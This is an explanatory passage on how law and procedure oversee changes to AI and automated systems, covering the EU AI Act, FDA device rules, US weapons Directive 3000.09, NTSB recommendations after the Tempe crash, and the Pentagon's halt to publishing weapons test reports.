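The EU AI Act contains the broadest legal duties of this kind, but they cover only high-risk civil systems and do not apply yet. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires these systems to record events automatically, and the organisations using them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Providers must monitor systems after sale, have procedures for managing changes, and repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Users with reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and report the risk.

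In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the Food and Drug Administration has already approved a plan for that change. A new threshold in diagnostic software can fall under this rule.

Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when an American autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system changes after its initial operational tests. A reviewer should get written confirmation that a new threshold counts as such a change, because a developer might describe it as an ordinary user setting. Decision-support software that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive. The US military has a procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder describes it as optional.

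None of these rules requires an alert when the rejection rate shifts, a fixed expiry date for target records, or a particular person's approval before anyone loosens a threshold. Those controls and the numerical conditions for suspension are proposals, but a buyer can write them into a supplier's contract, and a commander can impose them on a unit through standing orders.

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to require safety reports from companies testing self-driving cars, and asked Arizona to examine companies' safety plans before issuing permits. The NTSB can recommend such measures but cannot impose them.

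American weapons have become harder for outsiders to check. The Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons testing reports in August 2026, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The Pentagon said that cuts to its independent testing office would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes. Reviewers inside the military may still see the results, but legislators, journalists and foreign buyers will have to ask for the evidence that a threshold still works.
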